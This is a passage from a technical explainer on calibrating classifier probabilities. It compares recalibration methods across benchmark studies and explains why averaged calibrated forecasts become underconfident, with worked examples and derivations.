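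On six small datasets, Bao and colleagues' method usually had a lower calibration error than the linear maps. For a neural network on one of them, the error was 0.244 before calibration, 0.177 after temperature scaling, 0.139 after one-versus-rest isotonic regression, 0.108 after Dirichlet calibration and 0.061 with 15 output lists. But calibration error can also fall when a map merges cases. Bao and colleagues found that it kept falling when they allowed only a handful of lists, which they attribute to averaging rather than better calibration. A competing method in the same test, which splits the space of forecasts recursively, reached errors as low as 0.009, but its accuracy was no longer competitive. The accuracy of Bao and colleagues' method stayed close to that of the other methods. Its main limitation is computing time. With as many lists as calibration cases, the time for each assignment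 step grows with the cube of the number of cases.

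## Which recalibration methods do best in tests, and when do they do harm?

Many of the tests described so far come from papers that introduced one of the competing methods. Two larger studies from 2026 compare existing methods under the same conditions. Beta calibration ranks near the top in both, but their results for Venn-Abers prediction and Platt scaling differ, partly because the studies score the methods differently.

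### How to judge a recalibration method

Many papers rank methods by the ECE that remains after recalibration. A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that the true probabilities of 1,000 test cases spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster reports the true probabilities, another rounds them to the nearest of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives every case 0.5. All of them are perfectly calibrated, and on average they get roughly these scores:

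| Forecasts | ECE with 15 bins | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.039 | 0.167 |
| Rounded to five values | 0.023 | 0.170 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.013 | 0.250 |

ECE ranks the forecasters in exactly the wrong order. All of them are calibrated, so every gap that ECE measures is due to chance, and such gaps shrink as the number of cases in a bin grows. The true probabilities are spread over all 15 bins, with about 67 cases in each. The rounded forecasts put about 200 cases in each of five bins, and the constant forecast puts all 1,000 in one.

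Histogram binning gets the same advantage because it outputs only a few distinct values. As in Resin's comparison, ECE does not measure the refinement loss from merging cases. In one large group of two-class experiments in *CalArena*, histogram binning with equal numbers of cases per bin lowered ECE by 0.024, more than any other method, but had the worst Brier score, worse than no recalibration. On ImageNet it lowered the top-class ECE by 0.028, slightly more than vector scaling, but reduced accuracy by 74 percentage points.

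The constant forecast also does well on such measures in practice. Among the 21 classifiers Manokhin and Grønhaug tested, it came first on a calibration index derived from ECE, but only three others tended to do worse on log loss. Across ten public datasets, Fernandes Machado and colleagues found that tuning random forests and boosted trees to minimise the usual calibration measures could notably reduce their performance.

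Berta and colleagues measure how much a proper score falls after recalibration. No calibration map can lower the refinement loss, so if the expected score falls, the calibration loss must have fallen. If the map merges cases or fits noise, the score rises, which counts against the method. They use the Brier score for their main ranking because a single confident mistake can make the log loss infinite.

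This argument applies only when comparing the same classifier before and after recalibration. A classifier with a lower Brier score than another is not necessarily better calibrated.

### Nearly 2,000 experiments

Berta and colleagues built their benchmark from the stored predictions of trained classifiers. Each experiment pairs one classifier with one dataset. They fitted every calibration map on the validation predictions and scored it on the test predictions. The seven groups contain 1,791 experiments in total, which they round to nearly 2,000.

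Most of the experiments use tabular data. The classical group has eight models, including logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and two neural networks. The advanced group has 11 recent neural networks, including foundation models pretrained on many other tables. The image groups have only 41 experiments in total, eight of them on ImageNet.

Berta and colleagues mainly compare methods by their win rate. In each experiment, a method's win rate is the share of the other methods it beats on Brier score, and they average these shares over all experiments in a group. The uncalibrated forecasts count as one of the methods. With 20 methods, for instance, one that beats 12 of the other 19 has a win rate of 0.63 in that experiment.

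On classical tabular data with two classes, spline calibration, quadratic scaling and beta calibration did slightly better than the other methods, but the best win rate (the share of comparisons won) was only about 60%, against about 50% for the uncalibrated forecasts. On the advanced tabular models, the same three methods had win rates above 70%, while the uncalibrated forecasts were below 50%. On images, Platt scaling on log-odds came first with a win rate above 80%, and the uncalibrated forecasts were below 20%.

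Averaged over the three groups, quadratic scaling came first, followed by Platt scaling on log-odds and beta calibration, with spline calibration fourth. The three leaders all fit a logistic curve to logarithms of the probabilities. This table shows the average change in Brier score for nine of the methods, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images |
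|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | −0.0036 | −0.0025 | −0.032 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | −0.0030 | −0.0025 | −0.034 |
| Beta calibration | −0.0034 | −0.0025 | −0.032 |
| Spline calibration | −0.0035 | −0.0022 | −0.029 |
| Venn-Abers, merged | −0.0028 | −0.0016 | −0.035 |
| Isotonic regression | −0.0023 | −0.0015 | −0.030 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.0024 | −0.0014 | −0.028 |
| Platt scaling on raw probabilities | −0.0016 | −0.0005 | −0.011 |
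| Histogram binning, equal counts | +0.0044 | +0.0030 | −0.026 |

Gains on images are about ten times as large as those on tabular data. On tabular data, the gains are so small and vary so much between datasets that the 95% interval for every method's average includes zero. For quadratic scaling on classical tables, the interval runs from a loss of 0.0003 to a gain of 0.0075. The choice among the leading methods therefore matters much less than the choice between a smooth map and a binned one.

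The Brier score understates the harm done by isotonic regression's outputs of 0 and 1. The method improved the average Brier score in all three groups but worsened the average log loss, by 0.16, 0.03 and 0.23. Merged Venn-Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 0.016, 0.013 and 1.15. The 1.15 reduction, on images, shows that some of the uncalibrated image classifiers were very confident in wrong predictions.

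With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling had the best average win rate, followed by its diagonal version (structured vector scaling) and ordinary vector scaling. The changes in Brier score were:

| Method | Classical tabular | Advanced tabular | Images | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0063 | −0.0002 | −0.052 | not fitted |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0052 | −0.0002 | −0.048 | −0.0033 |
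| Vector scaling | −0.0050 | 0.0000 | −0.048 | 0.0000 |
| Spline, one-versus-rest | −0.0052 | −0.0003 | −0.044 | not fitted |
| Platt on log-odds, one-versus-rest | −0.0050 | 0.0000 | −0.045 | −0.0011 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.0041 | +0.0002 | −0.041 | −0.0032 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0036 | +0.0001 | −0.001 | not fitted |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0004 | +0.0006 | +0.101 | not fitted |

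How well one-versus-rest methods do depends on the number of classes. In a direct comparison on classical tabular datasets, structured matrix scaling beat the one-versus-rest spline in fewer than half of the experiments with three classes, but it won a larger share when the comparison also included datasets with four, five and six classes. On ImageNet, ensemble temperature scaling did best, lowering the Brier score by 0.0042. It takes a weighted average of the original forecast, the temperature-scaled forecast and a uniform one, with fitted weights.

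Recalibration is a prediction problem, so an ordinary machine-learning model can be trained to predict the outcome from the score. Berta and colleagues tried three kinds of boosted trees, and all three usually did worse than dedicated calibration methods. One of them, CatBoost, did better when they limited it to very shallow trees, and better still when they also prevented it from giving a higher-scoring case a lower probability.

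Some features of the benchmark may favour its winners. The team that ran it also invented quadratic scaling and structured matrix scaling, and had already tested both on TabRepo, the collection that supplies the classical tables. This concern applies less to beta calibration and Platt scaling on log-odds, which other researchers invented. All methods ran with fixed settings, which disadvantages those that need tuning, such as Dirichlet calibration. The two-class image results come from only three datasets.

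### Twenty-one classifiers and five methods

Manokhin and Grønhaug covered fewer methods but a wider range of classifiers, from naive Bayes and nearest neighbours to foundation models. They used the 30 two-class datasets in TabArena, which also supplied the advanced models in *CalArena*. They split each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and held out some of the remaining data for calibration. They compared five methods, namely isotonic regression, Platt scaling, beta calibration, Venn-Abers prediction and Pearsonify, a recent package that puts intervals around probabilities.

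On average, Venn-Abers prediction lowered the log loss by 14.17%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.75%. Isotonic regression raised it slightly and Pearsonify a lot. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67.1% of cases, compared with 63.2% for Venn-Abers and 49.8% for Platt scaling. Venn-Abers had fewer extreme failures than beta calibration and slightly more extreme successes.

The differences in Brier score were smaller. The average reductions were 4.14% for Venn-Abers prediction, 3.91% for beta calibration and 3.74% for isotonic regression. Beta calibration was again the most reliable, but it improved the Brier score in only 57.5% of cases.

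Three of the strongest classifiers usually did better on log loss without recalibration: TabICL (a foundation model for tables), CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine (which adds up a separate curve for each feature). But beta calibration improved the average rank of TabPFN, another strong foundation model. Manokhin and Grønhaug ran no significance tests, so small differences, such as the half a percentage point between Venn-Abers prediction and beta calibration, may be due to chance.

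### Why the two studies disagree

Venn-Abers prediction had the best average log loss in one study, but in the other it barely beat the uncalibrated forecasts on tabular data. One reason is that an average takes into account the size of each gain or loss, while a win rate only counts how often a method wins. Suppose method A lowers the loss by 40% on two datasets out of ten and raises it by 1% on the other eight, while method B lowers it by 3% on all ten. A has the better average change (−7.2% against −3%), but B beats A on eight datasets.

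Venn-Abers prediction pulls extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1, which greatly reduces the loss when a classifier makes very confident mistakes and raises it slightly when it doesn't. *CalArena* shows this pattern. In its two-class image group, Venn-Abers prediction had the largest average improvement in Brier score but only the fourth-best win rate. On classical tables, it lowered the average log loss more than beta calibration did (0.016 against 0.012) but lowered the Brier score less.

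The choice of classifiers adds to the difference. Manokhin and Grønhaug included naive Bayes, nearest neighbours and a simple neural network whose log loss tended to be worse than that of a constant forecast. Recalibration can produce very large improvements in such classifiers, and these dominate an average of percentage changes. The advanced group in *CalArena* contains only models near the top of a public ranking, and on these models beta calibration beat Venn-Abers prediction on average by both scores.

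The conflicting results for Platt scaling probably come from differences in its input. In *CalArena*, on the advanced tabular models, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.0025 with log-odds as input but by only 0.0005 with raw probabilities. On classical tables, Platt scaling on raw probabilities had a lower win rate than the uncalibrated forecasts. Manokhin and Grønhaug write Platt's formula with the "uncalibrated score" as its input and refer to scikit-learn's logistic regression. If they passed the classifiers' probabilities to it directly, their 49.8% is a result for the weaker version.

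The studies also use different baselines. Berta and colleagues recalibrate frozen models, so the classifier is the same before and after. Manokhin and Grønhaug train the uncalibrated model on all the training data but the recalibrated one on less, because they must set aside a calibration set. Their comparison therefore measures the combined effect of recalibration and a smaller training set, as they point out.

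Their own results show the second effect. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC depends only on the order of the cases, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that a monotone map leaves it unchanged apart from ties. Yet the AUC fell more often than it rose with every method, including beta calibration and Platt scaling. A smooth increasing map can't change the AUC, so the retrained classifiers must usually have been slightly worse.

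This affects all five methods alike, so it cannot explain their ranking, but it helps to explain why the strong models got worse. If developers already hold out data to choose a model's settings, the frozen-model results are the better guide. If they would have to take cases away from training, recalibration must first make up for that loss before it can improve the probabilities. The cross-validation procedure described earlier reduces the loss.

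### Simulations with a known true curve

With real data nobody knows the true calibration curve, so a test can only show that one method has a lower score than another. In a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *In-Depth Analysis of Miscalibration In Binary Classification*, Aavola (2025) instead simulated data from five known curves: a gentle S-shape, a steep rise, one with three plateaus (at 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98) joined by smooth transitions, and two irregular random curves. For each curve, Aavola took 10,000 evenly spaced scores, drew a label for each using its true probability, fitted five recalibration methods, and repeated this 100 times with new labels.

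The flexible methods came closest. Averaged over the 100 runs, the error of isotonic regression stayed within about 0.03 at every score on every curve, and Venn-Abers did about as well when the midpoint of its two probabilities was used. The average errors reached about 0.17 for histogram binning with 15 bins, 0.20 for beta calibration and 0.22 for Platt scaling on the raw scores. Beta calibration and Platt scaling each gave almost the same curve in every run, so their errors were systematic and more data would not have removed them.

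Beta calibration followed the S-shaped curve almost perfectly because Aavola generated that curve with the formula x³/(x³ + (1 − x)³), squeezed slightly to stay between 0.001 and 0.999. Without the squeezing, this is exactly the beta map with a = b = 3 and c = 0. No beta map can produce the plateaus. Platt scaling should have followed the steep curve closely, since that curve is essentially a logistic function of the score, but it made its largest errors there. The fitting software may be the cause.

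The design also favors isotonic regression. Averaging the errors over 100 runs cancels their random part, the main weakness of a flexible method, and 10,000 labels are more than most calibration sets contain. These advantages explain much of the contrast with *CalArena*, where smooth three-parameter curves beat isotonic regression on real classifiers.

### Too few cases, or too little to correct

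Since fitting d parameters on n cases costs about d/(2n) in log loss, a map that can remove a calibration loss of L is worth fitting only when n is larger than d/(2L). This gives a rough minimum size for the calibration set:

| Calibration loss to remove (log loss) | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Beta calibration | Full matrix, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 4,950 |
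| 0.001 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 49,500 |

The formula is too optimistic for very small sets, and a good penalty reduces the number of cases that a large map needs. Without a penalty, matrix scaling raised the average log loss by 7.6 and cut accuracy by more than four percentage points on the many-class image experiments in *CalArena*.

The table also shows why recalibration often harms a classifier that is already good. The smaller the classifier's calibration loss, the more cases recalibration needs to improve the forecasts. In the advanced many-class group in *CalArena*, the uncalibrated forecasts had the sixth-best average Brier score of 20 entries, and the best method improved on them by only 0.0003. Isotonic regression worsened the average log loss by 0.28.

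A simple precaution is to compare the log loss before and after recalibration on cases that were not used to fit the classifier or the map, and to keep the original forecasts if the difference is negligible. Cross-validation within the calibration set can supply these cases.

### When the class balance changes after fitting

Both large studies assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. In practice the source often changes, and one kind of change is simple to correct. Suppose a hospital calibrates a classifier where 10% of patients have a disease, then uses it in a clinic where 30% do. If sick patients have the same distribution of scores in both places, and so do healthy patients, only the class balance has changed.

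As in the derivation of beta calibration, the class balance enters the odds at a given score only as a factor, so the old odds need a single correction:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)],

where π is the share of positive cases in the calibration set and π′ the share in the new population. Here the factor is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.86. A patient with a calibrated probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, which become 0.96, a probability of 0.49. Without the correction, about half of the patients given 0.2 would turn out to be ill.

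The adjustment adds ln 3.86 = 1.35 to c in beta calibration, or to β in Platt scaling on log-odds, and leaves the slopes unchanged. With more than two classes, it multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

One can often estimate the new share of positives, π′, without new labels. Suppose that 80% of positive and 10% of negative calibration cases score above 0.5. If 31% of the clinic's patients do, then 0.8π′ + 0.1(1 − π′) = 0.31, which gives π′ = 0.3. Like the correction, this estimate assumes that the distribution of scores within each class has not changed. With some labelled patients from the clinic, one can fit the shift directly, which takes few cases because the shift is a single parameter.

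### Other changes in the data

A shift of the intercept is not enough if the cases themselves look different, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied such changes with 420 models on eight image tasks, including mammograms from different machines, tissue slides stained by different protocols, and wildlife photographs from new places. The study does not test the intercept correction, because class balance changed in only four tasks, always along with other things, and none of the compared methods adjusts for it.

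Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective remedy for a single model was to add a small number of texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set. This made calibration more robust under changed conditions whichever recalibration method they used. Methods designed specifically for changed data were not necessarily much better than simple ones.

The texture images probably make the fitted map lower confidence more, because a network can be confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes. Lower confidence helps when new data are harder than the old, but it makes forecasts underconfident when nothing has changed. This would fit their finding that better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on data like the original.

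Recalibration can also worsen calibration. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures. For recent models, recalibration clearly improved calibration on clean and mildly corrupted images, but the benefit shrank quickly as corruption increased. Under severe corruption, some recalibrated models were worse calibrated than the originals.

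Recalibration can do harm when a model's error on new data is in the opposite direction from its error on the data used to fit the calibration map. Suppose a model is underconfident on clean images and is right in 88% of the cases to which it gives 0.80. A map fitted to these images raises the forecasts to 0.88. If the model is right in only 70% of such cases on corrupted images, the map increases the error from 0.10 to 0.18. If the model is instead overconfident on clean images, the map lowers its forecasts, which also helps on the corrupted images.

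The evidence on corrupted images is limited because the study measured calibration by ECE, which has the problems described above. Roschewitz and colleagues also warn that artificial corruption may not behave like the changes that occur in practice. In their tests on more natural changes, models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both old and new data.

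The advantage of flexible maps also shrinks when the data change. Hekler and colleagues found that methods such as isotonic regression and splines lost some of their lead over temperature scaling as the data became more corrupted. The details of a curve fitted to the old data may no longer apply. The reliable solution is to collect labelled cases from the new source and fit the map again. With 500 such cases, the error in estimating the two parameters of Platt scaling on log-odds adds only about 0.002 to the expected log loss, so even a modest calibration error is worth correcting.

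## What happens when calibrated forecasts are averaged?

The simplest way to combine several models is to average their probabilities, a rule called the linear pool. The average of calibrated forecasts has a lower loss than the individual forecasts do on average, but it is no longer calibrated. Both the reduction in loss and the miscalibration grow as the forecasts differ more.

This example uses numbers from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado. Someone tosses two fair coins. An event always happens if both land heads, never happens if both land tails, and happens half the time if they differ. One forecaster sees only the first coin and the other sees only the second. A forecaster who sees heads knows the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so the right probability is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. After tails it is 0.25.

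| First forecast | Second forecast | Share of cases | How often the event happens | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1/4 | never | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1/4 | half the time | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1/4 | half the time | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1/4 | always | 0.75 |

Both forecasters are calibrated, but the average is not, because the event never happens when the average is 0.25 and always happens when it is 0.75. A calibration map fitted to the average would turn 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 into 0, 0.5 and 1.

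| Forecast | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Average | 0.03125 | 0.125 | 0.15625 | 0.490 |
| Recalibrated average | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.347 |

Averaging lowered the refinement loss by 0.0625, because the average depends on both coins, but raised the calibration loss by half as much. Anyone who judged the three forecasts by ECE alone would reject the average, because its ECE is 0.125 and each forecaster's is 0.

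### Why the average beats its typical member

For the Brier score, the gain from averaging has an exact formula. Let p₁, …, p_M be the forecasts for one case, p̄ their average and y the outcome. Then

(p̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared loss of the average forecast equals the average squared loss of the individual forecasts minus their variance. This follows from writing pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the models. The cross term is 2(p̄ − y) times the average of pᵢ − p̄, which is zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same proof line by line for unequal weights.

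In the coin example, the two forecasts differ in half the cases, and each is then 0.25 away from their average. The spread is therefore 0.0625 in those cases and 0.03125 overall, which equals the difference between 0.1875 and 0.15625.

The identity holds for every case, whatever the outcome, and requires no assumptions about how good or well calibrated the models are or where the data come from. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends it from squared error to a family of proper scores that includes the Brier score for any number of classes.

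The log loss is not in that family. Averaging still improves on the average member, because the logarithm is concave, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. For forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, the gain in Brier score is 0.04 whether or not the event happens, while the gain in log loss is 0.06 if it happens and 0.14 if it doesn't. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) gives an identity of the same form for other losses, but it requires combining the forecasts in a way that suits the loss, which for log loss is the logarithmic pool, not the plain average.

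### When the average also beats the better model

Beating the average member is a modest achievement, since a user could simply pick the best model. Suppose two models have Brier scores L₁ and L₂, with the first one better, and let D be the mean squared difference between their forecasts. Each forecast lies half the difference away from the average, so the spread is D/4 and the average scores

(L₁ + L₂)/2 − D/4.

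This is below L₁ when (L₂ − L₁)/2 < D/4, or

L₂ − L₁ < D/2.

The simple average of two forecasts has a lower Brier score than the better forecast only if the gap between their scores is less than half their mean squared difference, D. If the scores are 0.10 and 0.12, D must exceed 0.04, which means a root-mean-square difference of more than 0.2. That is a large difference for two good models trained on the same data.

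Unequal weights relax the condition. With weight w on the better model, the score is wL₁ + (1 − w)L₂ − w(1 − w)D, which is lowest at

w = 1/2 + (L₂ − L₁)/(2D).

So some weighted average beats the better model whenever the gap is smaller than D. Krüger shows that with more than two models, equal weights are the best fixed weights if all models have the same expected loss and every pair of models differs by the same amount. With two models, equal expected losses are enough.

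Including a second calibrated model in an average does not help if it uses no information beyond what the first one uses. Suppose the second forecaster in the coin example sees neither coin and always gives 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The gap between the two Brier scores is 0.0625, and D is also 0.25² = 0.0625, so the formula puts all the weight on the first forecaster. An equal average would score 0.203, worse than the first forecaster's 0.1875. The gap and D are equal whenever one calibrated forecast uses only part of the information behind another.

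Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, show how much disagreement among models can improve a combined forecast. They combined forecasts from five language models on 113 yes-or-no questions about world events, using a log score that gives 0 points to a constant 50% and 100 to perfect foresight. They tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models with at most three from each. The best combination used two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but the best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower, whereas leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1. Those two made similar forecasts, so each could replace the other. The exact gains are uncertain because they chose the best combination on the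 same 113 questions that they used to score it.

### Why the average is no longer calibrated

The coin example is one case of a general theorem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated whenever at least two forecasts that differ get positive weight. Hora had proved a similar result in 2004 for two forecasts of a continuous quantity.

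For two forecasts, the proof needs only one property of calibration. If p is calibrated, then

E[Yp] = E[p²],

because Y averages p among the cases with forecast p, so Yp averages p². Now let p̄ = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂, with w strictly between 0 and 1. Applying the property to each forecast gives

E[Yp̄] = wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²].

The Brier identity with y = 0 gives

E[p̄²] = wE[p₁²] + (1 − w)E[p₂²] − w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

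Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E[Yp̄] − E[p̄²] = w(1 − w)E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree. The left-hand side would be zero if p̄ were calibrated, so p̄ is not calibrated when the forecasts sometimes differ.

The left-hand side equals E[(Y − p̄)p̄], and Y − p̄ averages zero because both forecasts match the base rate. The positive sign therefore means that the error Y − p̄ is positively correlated with p̄. The event tends to happen more often than forecast when the average is high and less often when it is low, so the average is underconfident. This holds overall, but the error may go the other way at some values of p̄.

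Averaging forecasts does not add up the evidence behind them. In a simulation by Ranjan and Gneiting, two forecasters each see one of two independent pieces of evidence, x₁ and x₂, and the true probability is Φ(x₁ + x₂), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If both pieces of evidence have variance 1 and both equal 1, each forecaster correctly gives a probability of 0.76. The combined evidence implies Φ(2), or 0.98, but the average forecast is still 0.76.

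### How underconfident the average is

Krüger measures underconfidence by comparing the score that a forecast implies for itself with the score it actually gets. If a forecast p is right, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). Two lines give the difference for an average:

- actual score of the average = average actual score of the members − spread
- implied score of the average = average implied score of the members + spread

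The first line is the Brier identity, and the second follows from applying the identity to p̄². For calibrated members, the actual and implied scores are equal, so the average's actual score is better than its implied score by twice the spread. In the coin example, the average has an implied score of 0.21875 and an actual score of 0.15625. The difference of 0.0625 is twice the spread of 0.03125.

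The log loss behaves similarly. A forecast's entropy is the log loss we would expect if its probabilities were correct. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, by Rahaman and Thiery, points out that the entropy of an average forecast is never lower than the average entropy of its members. For example, coin forecasts of 0.25 and 0.75 each have an entropy of 0.562, while their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 0.693.

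To see the size of the error on the probability scale, one can fit a straight line to the true frequency as a function of p̄. A calibrated forecast gives a slope of 1. For M equally good calibrated forecasts, with the same correlation r between every pair, the slope is

M / (1 + (M − 1)r).

This is because the covariance between Y and a calibrated forecast equals the forecast's variance, V. Averaging M forecasts leaves the covariance at V but reduces the variance to V(1 + (M − 1)r)/M, and the slope is the covariance divided by the variance.

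| Correlation between forecasts | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The coin forecasts are uncorrelated, so their slope is 2, and the frequency rises from 0 to 1 as the average rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Models trained on the same data usually have highly correlated forecasts, and then averaging hardly harms calibration. It also hardly lowers the loss. (The large slopes in the first row can occur only if each forecast is weak, since many independent strong forecasts of the same event are impossible.)

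### When an average stays calibrated

The average of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts agree in every case, and then averaging doesn't improve them. The gain in Brier score equals the spread of the forecasts and the underconfidence is twice the spread, so any gain comes with underconfidence. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) concludes that if the members and their average are all top-class calibrated on the same regions of the data, the average is no more accurate than the mean accuracy of its members.

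Averaging is guaranteed to preserve only the weakest calibration condition, global balance. If each member's average forecast equals the base rate, so does the average of the pooled forecast. In the coin example, the pooled forecast averages 0.5 and the event happens half the time.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado write that the average of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the true frequency, given all the forecasts, depends on them only through their average. Meeting this condition does not ensure calibration. In the coin example, the average determines the frequency exactly but is still miscalibrated. When the condition holds, recalibrating the average recovers everything the forecasts jointly reveal, as it does for the coins. The condition fails if, for example, the forecast pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) correspond to different frequencies. Both pairs average 0.5, so no calibration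 map applied to the average can separate them, but a second model that takes both forecasts as inputs could.

In a simulation, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted two logistic models, one to each of two features. Both models were nearly calibrated, but their average was much less well calibrated.

### Why averaging overconfident models can improve calibration

Real classifiers are often overconfident, and averaging their forecasts can cancel part of this error because it adds underconfidence. Suppose the two forecasters still see one coin each but give probabilities other than 0.25 and 0.75.

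| Forecasts after tails and heads | Brier score, each | Calibration loss, each | Brier score, average | Calibration loss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.210 | 0.0225 | 0.205 | 0.080 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.210 | 0.0225 | 0.130 | 0.005 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.250 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0 |

The most overconfident forecasters, who are always certain and wrong in a quarter of cases, have the best average. It takes the values 0, 0.5 and 1 and is perfectly calibrated. Calibrating these forecasters before averaging would raise the Brier score of the average from 0.125 to 0.156, unless the average was also recalibrated. Averaging the underconfident forecasters in the first row more than triples their calibration loss.

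The two lines for the actual and implied scores explain this pattern. Define a model's excess loss as its actual Brier score minus the score it implies, which is positive for an overconfident model. Then

excess loss of the average = average excess loss of the members − 2 × spread.

Forecasters who give 0.1 and 0.9 have an excess loss of 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12, and the spread is 0.08. Their average is slightly underconfident, with an excess loss of 0.12 − 2 × 0.08 = −0.04, which is much closer to zero. If the spread is less than half the forecasters' excess loss, the average remains overconfident. When both forecasters see the same coin, the spread is zero and averaging changes nothing. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), Hora found that linear pooling can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts, but later work showed that the pool may remain overconfident if the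 forecasters are too similar.

The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. If two forecasters give normal distributions with means of 18 and 22 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the pooled distribution has a variance of 4 + 4 = 8 and a standard deviation of 2.8. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, prove that a linear pool is at least as dispersed, relative to the outcomes, as its least dispersed member. They suggest that this helps explain why linear pooling works in practice, where the individual distributions are often too narrow. Pooling can also overcorrect. *Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* analyses forecasters who are overconfident and overfitted to their data, such as the trees in a random forest, and concludes that the prediction intervals of their average contain the outcome too often.

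Results from trained networks are consistent with the formula. Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging 30 image classifiers lowered confidence on all three of their datasets. This improved calibration only where the individual networks were overconfident. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a study of El Niño forecasts, the individual networks had good top-class calibration, but their averages had a systematic bias.

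Whether the average is underconfident or overconfident can depend on the data. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) averaged the forecasts of language classifiers after temperature scaling each one. The average was underconfident on texts from the original source and overconfident on texts from another, probably because the individual classifiers became so overconfident on unfamiliar texts that averaging could not fully offset it.

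## What other rules combine probabilities, and what do they assume?

If two models both give an event a probability of 0.25, their average is also 0.25, but the right combined probability can be almost any number. It depends on the information each model uses, how much of that information they share and how common the event is. Ideally, one would compute a single probability from all the information behind the forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan explain that this is rarely possible, since only the forecasts are usually available. Each pooling rule therefore relies on an assumption about the missing information.

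| Rule | What it does | Result for 0.25 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | Averages the probabilities | 0.25 |
| Logarithmic pool | Averages the log-odds | 0.25 |
| Adding log-odds | Adds them, if the base rate is 50% | 0.10 |
| Extremised logarithmic pool | Multiplies the average log-odds by a factor, here 1.5 | 0.16 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | Passes the average through an S-shaped curve, here with both parameters at 2 | 0.156 |

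Trimmed pools drop the most extreme forecasts and average the rest, so they need at least three. Stacking fits its combining rule to labelled data, so the combined probability depends on that fit.

### Averaging log-odds

For two classes, the logarithmic pool is

ln(p/(1−p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.4 have odds of 4 and 2/3. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of 4 × 2/3, or 1.63, which gives p = 0.62.

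With more classes, let p_ik be the probability that model i gives to class k. The two pools are then

- linear: p_k = w₁ p_1k + … + w_M p_Mk
- logarithmic: p_k = (p_1k^w₁ × … × p_Mk^w_M) / Z

where Z is the sum of the products in brackets over all classes.

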